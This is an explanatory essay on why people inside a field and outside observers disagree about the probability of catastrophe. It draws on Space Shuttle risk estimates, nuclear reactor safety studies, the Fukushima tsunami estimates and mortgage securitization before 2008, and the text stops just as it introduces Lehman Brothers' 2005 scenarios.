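# Why insiders and outsiders disagree about the probability of catastrophe

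## What insiders, outsiders and catastrophe probabilities are

People who work in a field and outside observers often disagree about how likely the field is to cause a disaster, sometimes by a factor of a hundred. Either group may give the higher estimate. Engineers who ran nuclear reactors gave lower probabilities than their critics did, while specialists in nuclear war and in the risks of AI tend to give higher ones than generalist forecasters. Regulators and others who have to act on these estimates usually cannot check them, so they have to decide whose to use.

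An insider works in the field where the catastrophe would start, while an outsider judges the risk without working there. The definition of a catastrophe depends on the case. In surveys about AI and other global risks, it is usually the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the term "existential catastrophe" is reserved for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. For the Space Shuttle, the American crewed spacecraft that flew from 1981 to 2011, a catastrophe meant losing the vehicle and everyone aboard. The Shuttle is a good example for learning these terms because several groups estimated the probability of such a loss, and the vehicle then flew often enough to test some of their estimates.

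### The Shuttle estimates

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, records that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle near 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

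The Shuttle flew 135 times and NASA lost two, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. If every flight carried the same risk p, the probability of exactly two losses would be 9,045 × p² × (1 − p)¹³³, where 9,045 is the number of ways to pick two flights out of 135. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 gives a probability of about 0.24, so two losses would be unremarkable. Management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 gives about 0.0000009. Two losses are therefore about 260,000 times more probable under the engineers' estimate.

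NASA's later estimates suggest that even the engineers, the pessimists of 1986, were too optimistic by a factor of about ten when they put the risk at 1 in 100. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applies the risk model that NASA had built up over 30 years of flying to the Shuttle as it stood at each milestone. It finds that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, then fell in steps after the two accidents, ending almost ten times lower than it began. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces the study's estimates of 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 for other early ones. An earlier version of the study, which collectSPACE carried in 2011, gave 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

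The flight record alone cannot support the reconstruction. NASA lost one Shuttle in the first 25 flights, and the probability of exactly one loss in 25 is 0.20 whether the risk per flight is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. The record therefore rules out management's number but not a tenfold range of risks above it. The case for the higher figure rests on the model and on what investigators learned from the wreckage about seals and foam.

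### Kinds of insider and outsider

Feynman also asked how likely the Shuttle's three main engines were to make a mission fail, and he got four different answers. Even in the Shuttle's case, then, the disagreement was more complicated than engineers against managers.

| Who answered | Estimated chance per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
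| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The engineers who built the engine gave an estimate closer to that of NASA's management than to that of NASA's engineers. The person with the least at stake gave the highest estimate, which was probably too high. No main engine ever destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights, and the chance of such a record would have been about 26% if the risk per flight were 1 in 100, and 7% if it were 2 in 100. This comparison is rough, since a mission can fail without the loss of a Shuttle and the engines improved over the years.

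Insiders have different kinds of jobs. Some build or run the system, like the Rocketdyne engineers. Others manage it and answer for its budget and schedule. Others study how it could go wrong, like Louis Ullian, the range safety officer who reviewed the history of rocket failures. A virologist who modifies a virus and an epidemiologist who studies outbreaks are both loosely insiders to a pandemic, but their work gives them different knowledge and different stakes.

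Outsiders differ from one another at least as much as insiders do. Feynman was a specialist from another discipline, with months of access to documents and staff, while a member of the public may know only what is in the news. Superforecasters fall between the two. They are generalists with top accuracy records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament on existential risk with 170 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half subject specialists. Studies of this kind call the specialists "domain experts", usually based on their publications or work history, and the label can cover both people who build a technology and people whose job is to study its risks.

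### How a warning became normal

Feynman guessed that NASA's managers either gave their figure to assure the government of the agency's perfection and keep its funding, or believed the figure, which would mean they had barely been talking to their own engineers.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that she went to the archives expecting to find managers who had broken the rules, but found an organisation that had followed them. She calls what happened the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a departure from the design as ordinary while staying within the rules.

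In Challenger's case, the departure was damage to the O-rings, rubber seals between the segments of the solid rocket boosters that hot gas was not supposed to reach. *Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists gas-sealing anomalies on 14 of the 24 flights before Challenger, including all of the last ten. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why so many warnings had little effect. Some were mixed, since a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Some were weak, because they arose in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected a repeat. Eventually the warnings became routine, and engineers came to see erosion as normal in a working booster. Schedule pressure discouraged a long investigation of a fault that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. The higher review boards could not correct the judgement, because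 they depended on the project groups for their engineering analysis.

Feynman's objection to the reasoning holds regardless of one's opinion of the people involved. On one flight, a ring eroded to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an earlier test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". But the designers had intended no erosion. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed, and the uncracked two-thirds should not be counted as a safety margin.

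In Vaughan's account, engineers as well as managers had judged the seals fit to fly, launch after launch, so the accident was not simply a case of managers ignoring engineers who knew better. On the eve of the accident, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did advise against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them. It was 36°F at liftoff. The pattern recurred with Columbia, as insulating foam had been falling off the Shuttle's fuel tank for years before a piece fatally damaged the orbiter's wing. A few days after that accident, the programme's manager discounted foam as the cause, saying "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan also cautions critics that it was after the accidents that flying with these flaws looked deviant to outsiders.

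### Where the numbers come from

A catastrophe probability comes from counting past events, from an engineering model or from somebody's judgement, and most figures in circulation combine these methods. Ullian counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, about 1 in 25. Many of the failures were on early flights of new designs, so 1 in 50 seemed fairer for a mature rocket, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care over parts and inspection. Both adjustments to the observed frequency are judgements.

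When there are too few failures to estimate a failure rate directly, engineers use a model, usually a probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the sequences of faults that could end in disaster, estimate the probability of each step, multiply along each sequence and add up the results. NASA made little use of the method before the Challenger disaster. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reports that the National Research Council afterwards found the agency was relying too heavily on qualitative assessment. The method can underestimate risk because a sequence nobody thought of adds nothing to the total. Benjamin and his co-authors estimate that the real risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed model would have produced at the time. Cross and Vesely note in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new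 rockets fail early on far more often than such models predict, because the models describe a mature vehicle whose first faults engineers have already found and removed.

When neither counts nor models are adequate, analysts can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a common version, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert studies the background material and makes a private estimate with written reasons. The group then discusses its disagreements, and each member makes a second estimate without having to reach consensus.

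The procedure exists because casual estimates are unreliable. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, gives the example of a colleague who has often driven to the airport and says the trip takes at most 45 minutes. When asked if it has ever taken longer, he recalls a 60-minute trip that made him miss his flight, and raises his maximum to 65. Words are worse than numbers because people interpret them differently. When senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency assigned probabilities to the word "likely", the lowest probability they gave it varied across four orders of magnitude.

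No method of questioning experts can supply knowledge they lack. Morgan warns that people may know a subject thoroughly and still have little basis for predicting it, especially when the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that research has found no correlation between credentials or peers' recommendations and the quality of a person's judgements about uncertain facts. This weakens any argument that insiders deserve more weight because of their credentials or their standing among peers.

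### Calibration, and the two views of a case

Calibration would show that someone's judgements are good. It is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. The test for ranges is similar. If an expert gives ranges that they are 98% sure contain the true value, the true value should fall outside 2% of them. Morgan's summary of 21 studies, with over 10,000 questions, shows that people gave ranges that were too narrow in nearly every study. Physicists made the same mistake with the speed of light. For more than two decades, the official uncertainty range around the recommended value did not contain the figure they accept today.

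One cause of overconfidence is how people approach a forecast. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school curriculum and textbook. After a year's work, everyone privately guessed that a finished draft was about two years away. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

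The guess of two years came from the inside view, which judges a case from its own details, here the chapters written so far and the plan for the rest. The outside view judges it from how often similar cases ended badly. Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in this instance a fluke and argues for using that view on general grounds. It may be more telling that Fox, as much an insider as anyone in the room, knew the figures and had still guessed about two years. But insiders do not always take the inside view. Ullian, an insider by any definition, took the outside view of the Shuttle when he counted rockets.

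The outside view depends on a set of similar cases, the reference class, which is difficult to choose. Ullian's class gave a failure rate of 1 in 25. Benjamin and colleagues cite a worldwide count of launch vehicles from 1957 to 1999, with 390 failures in 4,378 attempts, or 1 in 11. NASA officials rejected Ullian's class because his rockets carried no crew and a crewed programme takes more care. Their objection was fair, but it became a bad argument when they offered almost nothing to replace the class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Hájek argues that versions of the problem affect not only the definition of probability as frequency but also its rivals, including probability as personal belief. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistics gives some help to people who make many predictions at once, but does not solve the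 problem for a single case. Human extinction and the first loss of control over an AI system are single cases, and anyone can pick a class of past events that makes them look common or unheard of.

### Why quiet years settle so little

The arithmetic is easier in odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, because evidence multiplies them. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 10% is 1 to 9. Someone who in 1981 thought the Shuttle engineers' figure and the managers' figure equally likely to be right would have started with odds of 1 to 1. Twenty-four safe flights had a probability of 0.79 on the engineers' figure and almost exactly 1 on the managers', so by January 1986 the odds had moved only to about 1.3 to 1 in the managers' favour. The loss of Challenger was a thousand times more probable on the engineers' figure, so it moved the odds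 to nearly 800 to 1 in the engineers' favour.

That second step has no useful equivalent for a catastrophe that would also end forecasting. Suppose one group gives a 1% chance of catastrophe from 2027 through 2100, another gives 10%, and each spreads the risk evenly over the 74 years. The yearly risks are then about 1 in 7,400 and 1 in 700. The probability of five years without a catastrophe is 0.9993 on the 1% view and 0.9929 on the 10% view. The ratio is 1.006, so someone who initially gave the two views equal probability would now give the 1% view a probability of 50.2%. If both groups instead expected all the risk to fall within the first ten years, that probability would be 51.2% after five years without a catastrophe. If none had happened by the end of 2100, it would still be only 52.4%.

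Nobody can satisfactorily score a one-off forecast of a rare event, because checking whether someone's 1% forecasts come true 1% of the time takes hundreds of such forecasts with known outcomes. Superforecasters earned their reputation in tournaments whose questions resolved soon and often. Those tournaments could not test whether the skill carries over to a single event decades away.

Lesser events can provide evidence about the risk of catastrophe that years without one do not. Feynman argued that if the Shuttle's true risk was not tiny, flights would show troubles and near failures well before a disaster, and a statistician could use these to estimate the risk. But somebody has to decide what counts as a near failure, and at NASA the people who decided had come to treat trouble with the booster seals as routine.

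### Three candidate explanations

Selection may have made the groups different before their members learned anything from their work, because people who think a technology is safe go to work on building it, while people who fear it go to work on its dangers. If so, builders should give low probabilities of catastrophe, hazard researchers high ones, and outsiders something in between.

Incentives may bias people's estimates. A person's salary, budget or standing can depend on a danger looking small, or on it looking large if they raise money to study it. If incentives do have this effect, builders and managers should again give low estimates and hazard specialists high ones, but a person's estimate should also shift when their interests change.

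Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by doing the work and cannot easily put into words or pass on to outsiders, such as a sense of which faults matter. If it explains the disagreement, insiders' estimates of the probability of catastrophe could be higher or lower than outsiders', depending on what the insiders know, but insiders who do the same work should lean the same way.

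## Reactor accidents: engineers' calculations, the accident record and public fear

Nuclear engineers most want to prevent a core melt, in which the uranium fuel loses its cooling and overheats until it melts. This can happen even after the reactor is shut down, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel and pumps must keep cooling it. By 1975, commercial reactors in the United States had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a melt. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record rules out only a risk above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. Engineers thought the true risk was hundreds of times smaller, but they could support such an estimate only by calculation.

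An earlier estimate came from a poll of experts, which the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) cited in 1957. The experts put the probability of the worst kind of accident at around 1 in a million per reactor-year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, also admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability.

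### Event trees, fault trees and a flood

A probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor combines two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. Fault trees supply the probabilities for those branches. Each starts with the failure of one system and traces back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

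Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once in 20 years and then depends on three diesel generators, any one of which can power the cooling pumps. A generator can fail to start because of a fuel fault (4 in 1,000 attempts), a starter fault (4 in 1,000) or an operator's mistake (2 in 1,000). Any of these is enough, so the analyst adds them and gets 1 in 100. The pumps stop only if all three generators fail, so the analyst multiplies the three 1-in-100 chances together and gets 1 in a million. With one power cut every 20 years, the plant should lose its cooling once in 20 million years.

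Now suppose the three generators are in the same basement near the sea, and once in 1,000 years a flood brings down the power lines and fills the basement. The plant then loses its cooling about once in 1,000 years, 20,000 times as often as the first calculation implied. A fourth generator in the basement would make almost no difference. The risk now depends on how often the sea floods the basement, which someone who has spent a career maintaining diesel generators may not know.

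A shared cause less dramatic than a flood can also make the calculation badly wrong. If the same crew services all three generators, and 1 failure in 100 comes from a mistake the crew made on every machine, the probability of losing all three rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, use the same three 1-in-100 failures to argue that operators get plenty of practice before a disaster when failures are independent, whereas a flood can disable everything the first time it happens. With independent failures, over 10,000 power cuts operators would expect any given generator to fail about 100 times and any given pair to fail together about once, while the chance of having lost all three would be only 1%.

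### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC began the first full calculation of accident risk for power reactors in 1972. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, published the results that year. The *Reactor Safety Study*, better known as WASH-1400, estimated the risk of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000).

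The executive summary estimated a 1 in a million chance each year that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, the same as the chance that a meteorite would. The team acknowledged that nobody could prove it had considered every important kind of accident, but argued that its systematic search made an omission unlikely.

Criticism of the study led the NRC to convene a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its members were past critics of the study, past defenders and people new to the dispute. The group endorsed the method. It could not tell whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but it was certain that the stated uncertainty was much too small. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed when Robert MacNeil asked whether this meant that the findings might be right but nobody could measure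 whether they were.

The group's best example concerned the control rods that stop the nuclear reaction. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would fail together, and tests suggested that a single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods failed independently, the probability was 1 in a trillion. If the other two rods also failed in 1% of single-rod failures, it was 1 in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two, 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million, which is about 500 times higher. The two averages reflect different assumptions about which model is more likely to be right, and the team had no evidence for either assumption. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind", though they did not think this calculation decided the overall result.

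Some of the errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The main analysis gave operators little credit for improvising, and a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed how much improvising could matter. The fire disabled several safety systems that engineers had regarded as independent. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure-relief valves, and their only source of cooling water was a pump too small for the job. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely. The fire was evidence that the trees understated both the danger of shared causes and people's ability to rescue a reactor, but nobody knew how to put numbers on either.

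Analysts closer to the industry thought the review group had been too noncommittal about the study's central estimate. In Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, they concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high. But they also found its error bars 13 times too narrow, so they agreed with Lewis that the study was overconfident.

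The NRC accepted the review. In a statement that its chairman sent to Congress on 18 January (Hendrie, 1979), the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and called the overall risk figure unreliable. It still supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the trees to compare accident sequences, but the commission warned them not to place high confidence in probabilities far too low to check against experience.

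Two months later, on 28 March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, explains how the accident revived a method that had seemed finished. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk. Months before the accident, the Lewis group had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect these findings.

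The accident was also some evidence about the probability of a melt. Lewis and colleagues cite an NRC staff count of 659 reactor-years for American and foreign reactors of this general type. The chance of at least one melt in that time would be about 3% if the true risk were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and 28% if it were 1 in 2,000. One melt therefore raised the odds in favour of the higher figure about ninefold, which is considerable but far from conclusive evidence.

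Wellock traces the study's troubles to the AEC's wish to convince the public that reactors were safe. That fits the incentive explanation, but the clearest sign of that wish is how confidently the summary presented the probabilities. The reviewers found some errors that raised the estimates and others that lowered them, and did not conclude that the central estimate was too low.

### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

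Flooded basements contributed to the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and its emergency diesel generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site and stopped every running generator except one at Unit 6. That generator kept Units 5 and 6 safe, but the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated possible tsunami heights several times. According to TEPCO's accident report, the ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above the reference level.

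| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Highest water at a nearby port in the 1960 Chilean tsunami | 3.1 |
| 2002 | Method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 |
| 2008 | Trial assuming a great earthquake off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 at the water intakes, up to 15.7 on the site |
| 2008 | Trial based on research into a tsunami in the year 869 | 7.8–8.9 at the water intakes |
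| 2009 | Civil engineers' method with newer seabed data | 6.1 |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 13 at the shore, 11.5–15.5 around Units 1 to 4 |

The 15.7-metre estimate came from a disagreement over the reference class. The civil engineers' method, the industry standard, left out tsunamis from the deep trench off Fukushima, where there was no record of a great earthquake. In 2002 the government's earthquake research body had treated the trench as a whole and warned that a great earthquake could happen anywhere along it. TEPCO's civil engineering group tried out that assumption by moving the source of an 1896 tsunami south along the trench.

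On 10 June 2008 the group presented the result to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, and Masao Yoshida, the department's manager. Muto and Yoshida asked for more work on countermeasures. On 31 July the group told them that an offshore breakwater might cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. They decided that the company would ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and would keep using the existing method in the meantime. The company made small changes, such as raising and sealing pump motors, to suit the 5.7-metre and later the 6.1-metre estimate.

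Some people inside TEPCO seem to have expected a higher tsunami. *Document shows TEPCO recognized risk of huge tsunami at Fukushima plant*, in the *Japan Digital Archive*, describes a paper handed out at an internal meeting in September 2008 that called measures against a higher tsunami "indispensable". TEPCO answered that even experts disagreed about the earthquake, and they did. One specialist TEPCO consulted thought it should include the trench earthquake, and another called the question difficult. A member of the government research body told the company it could ignore the warning only if it had positive evidence for doing so.

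At a regulatory meeting in June 2009, the earthquake scientist Yukinobu Okamura asked why TEPCO's safety report did not mention the earthquake of 869. TEPCO had left tsunamis to a final report, which still had no delivery date in 2011. According to the timeline in TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, the company explained its findings to the regulator in March 2011, the month of the Fukushima disaster.

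Japanese institutions have disagreed about whether the company should have foreseen the disaster. The parliament's investigation commission, NAIIC, called the accident man-made and wrote that it "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court reversed that ruling in June 2025, finding that the tsunami was "not foreseeable", as Nuclear Engineering International reports. According to USALI's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, the rulings differed because the lower court thought the 2002 warning credible, while the High Court treated it as one opinion among many.

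In the defence's favour, nobody on either side of the dispute had predicted the magnitude 9.0 earthquake, which ruptured several parts of the fault together. The government had warned of magnitude 8.2, and the 15.7-metre estimate came close to the actual flood height partly by luck. A breakwater begun in July 2008 would also have been unfinished in March 2011, although watertight rooms might have taken less time.

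But justifying a low core-melt probability required evidence that large waves were rare, not just a lack of proof that one was coming. If a wave above 10 metres would disable the backups, a melt risk of 1 in 20,000 per year requires such waves to occur less than once every 20,000 years on average. Several hundred years of earthquake records could not establish that. The managers waited because the science was unsettled, which in practice meant running the plant as though such waves were that rare.

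TEPCO's own engineers calculated the 15.7-metre figure, so this was not a case of outsiders seeing what insiders missed. As at NASA, the people with the higher estimate worked a level or two below the people who decided, and they had no authority over the schedule or the money.

### Counting the core melts

Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), compared the calculations with the worldwide accident record. They counted three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, a rate between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000 per reactor-year. A risk of 1 in 10,000, which they took as a cautious figure for modern assessments, would have produced about one event. The WASH-1400 figure would have produced fewer than one.

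The count depends on which events qualify. For each count, the table below gives the probability of seeing at least that many events in 12,500 reactor-years, the middle of the range, if the true rate were one per 20,000 reactor-years.

| What is counted | Number | Observed rate | Probability at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every core that melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.05% |
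| Each of the three accidents once | 3 | 1 in 4,200 | 2.6% |
| Only Three Mile Island and Fukushima, whose reactors were of the types in WASH-1400 | 2 | 1 in 6,250 | 13% |

The 0.05% is misleading because it treats the three Fukushima cores as independent, when one flood disabled them all. Fukushima should count once in a test of the calculated rate, but three times in a tally of how often reactors have melted. Leaving out Chernobyl, a Soviet design with a graphite core, is fair to Rasmussen's team, who never analysed one. But that design's years should then also be removed from the total, which would make the 13% somewhat smaller. Adding the partial melts at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 would double the number of accidents to six.

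The world's roughly 400 reactors have added between 5,000 and 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima without another meltdown. That lowers the three-accident rate to about 1 in 6,000 and raises the 2.6% chance to between 6% and 7%. The record therefore suggests, but does not prove, that 1 in 20,000 was several times too low for the reactors people built and ran. It is much stronger evidence against the view of industry analysts that the study was too pessimistic. Dividing the study's average by 12 gives a risk below 1 in 100,000, and at that rate the chance of even two such accidents in 12,500 reactor-years is under 1%.

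Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette reach a harsher verdict in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), writing that statistical studies have almost universally found that the industry's method dramatically underestimates accident risk. They compiled a database with more than three times as many accidents as studies that relied on the official severity scale. A larger database helps with estimating the frequency of small and medium accidents, but most of its entries are not core melts. Statisticians who use them to estimate the frequency of the worst accidents have to assume how severity is distributed, so their estimates also depend on a model.

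The industry usually replies that the record of old reactors does not predict the safety of new ones. Rasmussen's team had already made this argument when they warned readers not to multiply their figure by the 1,000 reactors then expected for the year 2000. Cars and aircraft had become safer with experience, they argued, and reactors would too. Some evidence supports this. Their study found a check-valve weakness that was the largest contributor to the melt risk in one reactor type, and the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. Wheatley and his co-authors also find that accidents per plant became less frequent after Chernobyl.

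The reply is a weaker defence of the reactors already running. Fukushima Daiichi's six units opened between 1971 and 1979, and the three that melted down were still producing power in 2011. Better pumps would not have corrected the low estimate of how high the sea could rise. A new design also has no operating record, so its low accident probability comes entirely from the kind of calculation in dispute. New rockets, for example, have failed in their early flights far more often than such calculations predicted.

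Another objection would apply to new reactors as much as to old ones. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points out that the calculation assumes the events that start an accident are independent of the condition of the plant's protections. But a botched repair could both start an accident and disable the equipment meant to stop it. Multiplying the separate failure rates would then give too low a result, even if each rate were accurate.

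The NRC now uses probabilistic assessments throughout its work, but it says it combines them with qualitative engineering judgement.

### What the public and the experts meant by risk

While engineers argued over the probability of a meltdown, psychologists were studying why the public feared nuclear power so much more than specialists did. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked four groups of Americans to judge the risk of dying from 30 activities and technologies, including smoking and surgery. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, both ranked nuclear power first. Members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth. Fifteen experts in risk assessment ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles first.

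The League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year of all 30 hazards, so greatly overestimating those deaths does not explain why they disagreed with the experts. For an especially disastrous year, they multiplied their estimate by about 100, far more than for most other hazards. They also judged nuclear power to be involuntary, unfamiliar and dreadful. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths in a typical year.

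The two groups could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about the risk. A hazard that kills 100 people every year and one that kills 100,000 people once in 1,000 years both average 100 deaths a year. Someone who ranks hazards by average deaths will rate them equal, but someone who gives extra weight to catastrophes will rate the second as worse. Expertise in reactors cannot settle this disagreement because it is about values.

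The disagreement was also about facts, because the average number of deaths from a rare disaster depends on its probability. If the disaster in this example happened once in 100 years, average deaths would be 1,000 a year instead of 100. The experts' low ranking of nuclear power depended on catastrophic accidents being very rare, and the Lewis group thought nobody could estimate that kind of probability precisely. Even so, the accident record does not support the many respondents who imagined tens of thousands of deaths in a single year. Chernobyl, the worst accident so far, killed about 30 people within months, although later cancers may account for thousands more deaths.

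Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine such studies in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001). They found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public because of their expertise, or that they judge them more accurately. The early studies used few experts and defined expertise loosely. In later ones, the experts differed from the public in sex, education and other characteristics that also go with lower ratings of risk, so the researchers could not tell whether expertise had produced the gap. Accuracy was even harder to establish because there was no agreed true value to compare the answers with for a hazard like nuclear power.

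The objection about expertise especially weakens the contrast between first place and twentieth. The fifteen experts included a geographer, an economist, a lawyer and a biologist. They assessed risks for a living, but most of them were as much outsiders to reactor operation as the members of the League of Women Voters.

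## The 2008 financial crisis: what people in the mortgage business believed

House prices in twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Mortgage defaults spread, and many bonds collapsed that rating agencies had classed as almost riskless. By late 2008 the banks' losses had nearly brought down the financial system. In this case, the catastrophe is the nationwide fall in prices and the banks' losses, and the insiders are the people who packaged, rated and traded mortgages. The insiders acted as though such a fall was very unlikely, and economists have argued ever since about whether the insiders believed it.

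### Pools and slices

To securitize mortgages, a bank pools a couple of thousand of them and sells bonds that pay out what the borrowers pay in. The bonds are ranked in slices, or tranches. The lowest slice absorbs the first losses, and the top slice loses money only when the slices beneath it have nothing left. In pools of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit), the slices below the top often made up more than 20% of the total. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) explain in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* that with this protection, if lenders recovered half of each foreclosed loan, 40% of the borrowers could lose their homes before the top slice lost any money.

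Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, use two loans to show how the risk of a top slice depends on the correlation between defaults. Each loan has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. The top slice pays $1 unless both loans default. If the defaults are independent, that happens 1% of the time, so the slice is ten times safer than either loan. If the loans always default together, it happens 10% of the time, and the slice is no safer than either loan. In between, the probability is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the defaults. With each loan's default probability still at 10%, a correlation of 0.2 gives 2.8% and a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%.

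House prices are the obvious reason mortgage defaults are correlated. A borrower who loses a job can sell the house and repay the loan if the house is worth more than the debt. When prices fall everywhere, borrowers across the country lose that option at the same time.

Suppose 100 equal mortgages each have a 10% chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if more than 40 of them default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, in which each borrower has a 50% chance of default, and that the chance is 7.9% otherwise, so the average is still 10%. The top slice then loses money almost 5% of the time. Nearly all the risk comes from the shared cause, the fall in prices, as it did with the diesel generators in the flooded basement.

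Banks then repeated the process by pooling slices with a middling rating, BBB, from 90 to 100 mortgage deals and slicing the new pool. The result was a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), whose upper slices were again rated AAA, the top rating. Coval and his co-authors simulated both stages. When they raised the default probability of the underlying loans from 5% to 10%, the top slice of an ordinary pool lost 0.01% of its expected value, while a middle slice of the CDO, also rated AAA, lost half.

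### What the ratings implied and what happened

Fitch, one of the three large rating agencies, assumed in its CDO model that an AAA bond had a 0.19% chance of defaulting within ten years and a BBB bond a 3.74% chance. It took these figures from the default history of corporate bonds.

Foote and his co-authors found that, among securities issued in 2006, investors lost money on fewer than 10% of the AAA slices cut directly from mortgage pools, but on about 90% of the AAA slices of CDOs made from mortgage bonds. That 90% is more than 450 times Fitch's 0.19%.

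That multiple is rough, partly because people disagree about what counts as failure. This count includes any slice that took any loss. Other tallies count downgrades, and Benmelech's *The Credit Rating Crisis* reports more than 11,000 downgrades of AAA securities. But a bond can be downgraded and still pay in full, as most of the AAA mortgage slices did. The agencies also insist, as Coval and colleagues note, that a rating only ranks bonds from safer to riskier and doesn't promise a particular default rate. That defence fails for the CDO ratings, because an AAA slice should at least have been safer than a BBB company bond.

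### The analysts' own probabilities

Insiders did put a number on the catastrophe. In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers published scenarios for a pool of new subprime loans. Foote and colleagues reproduce these scenarios.

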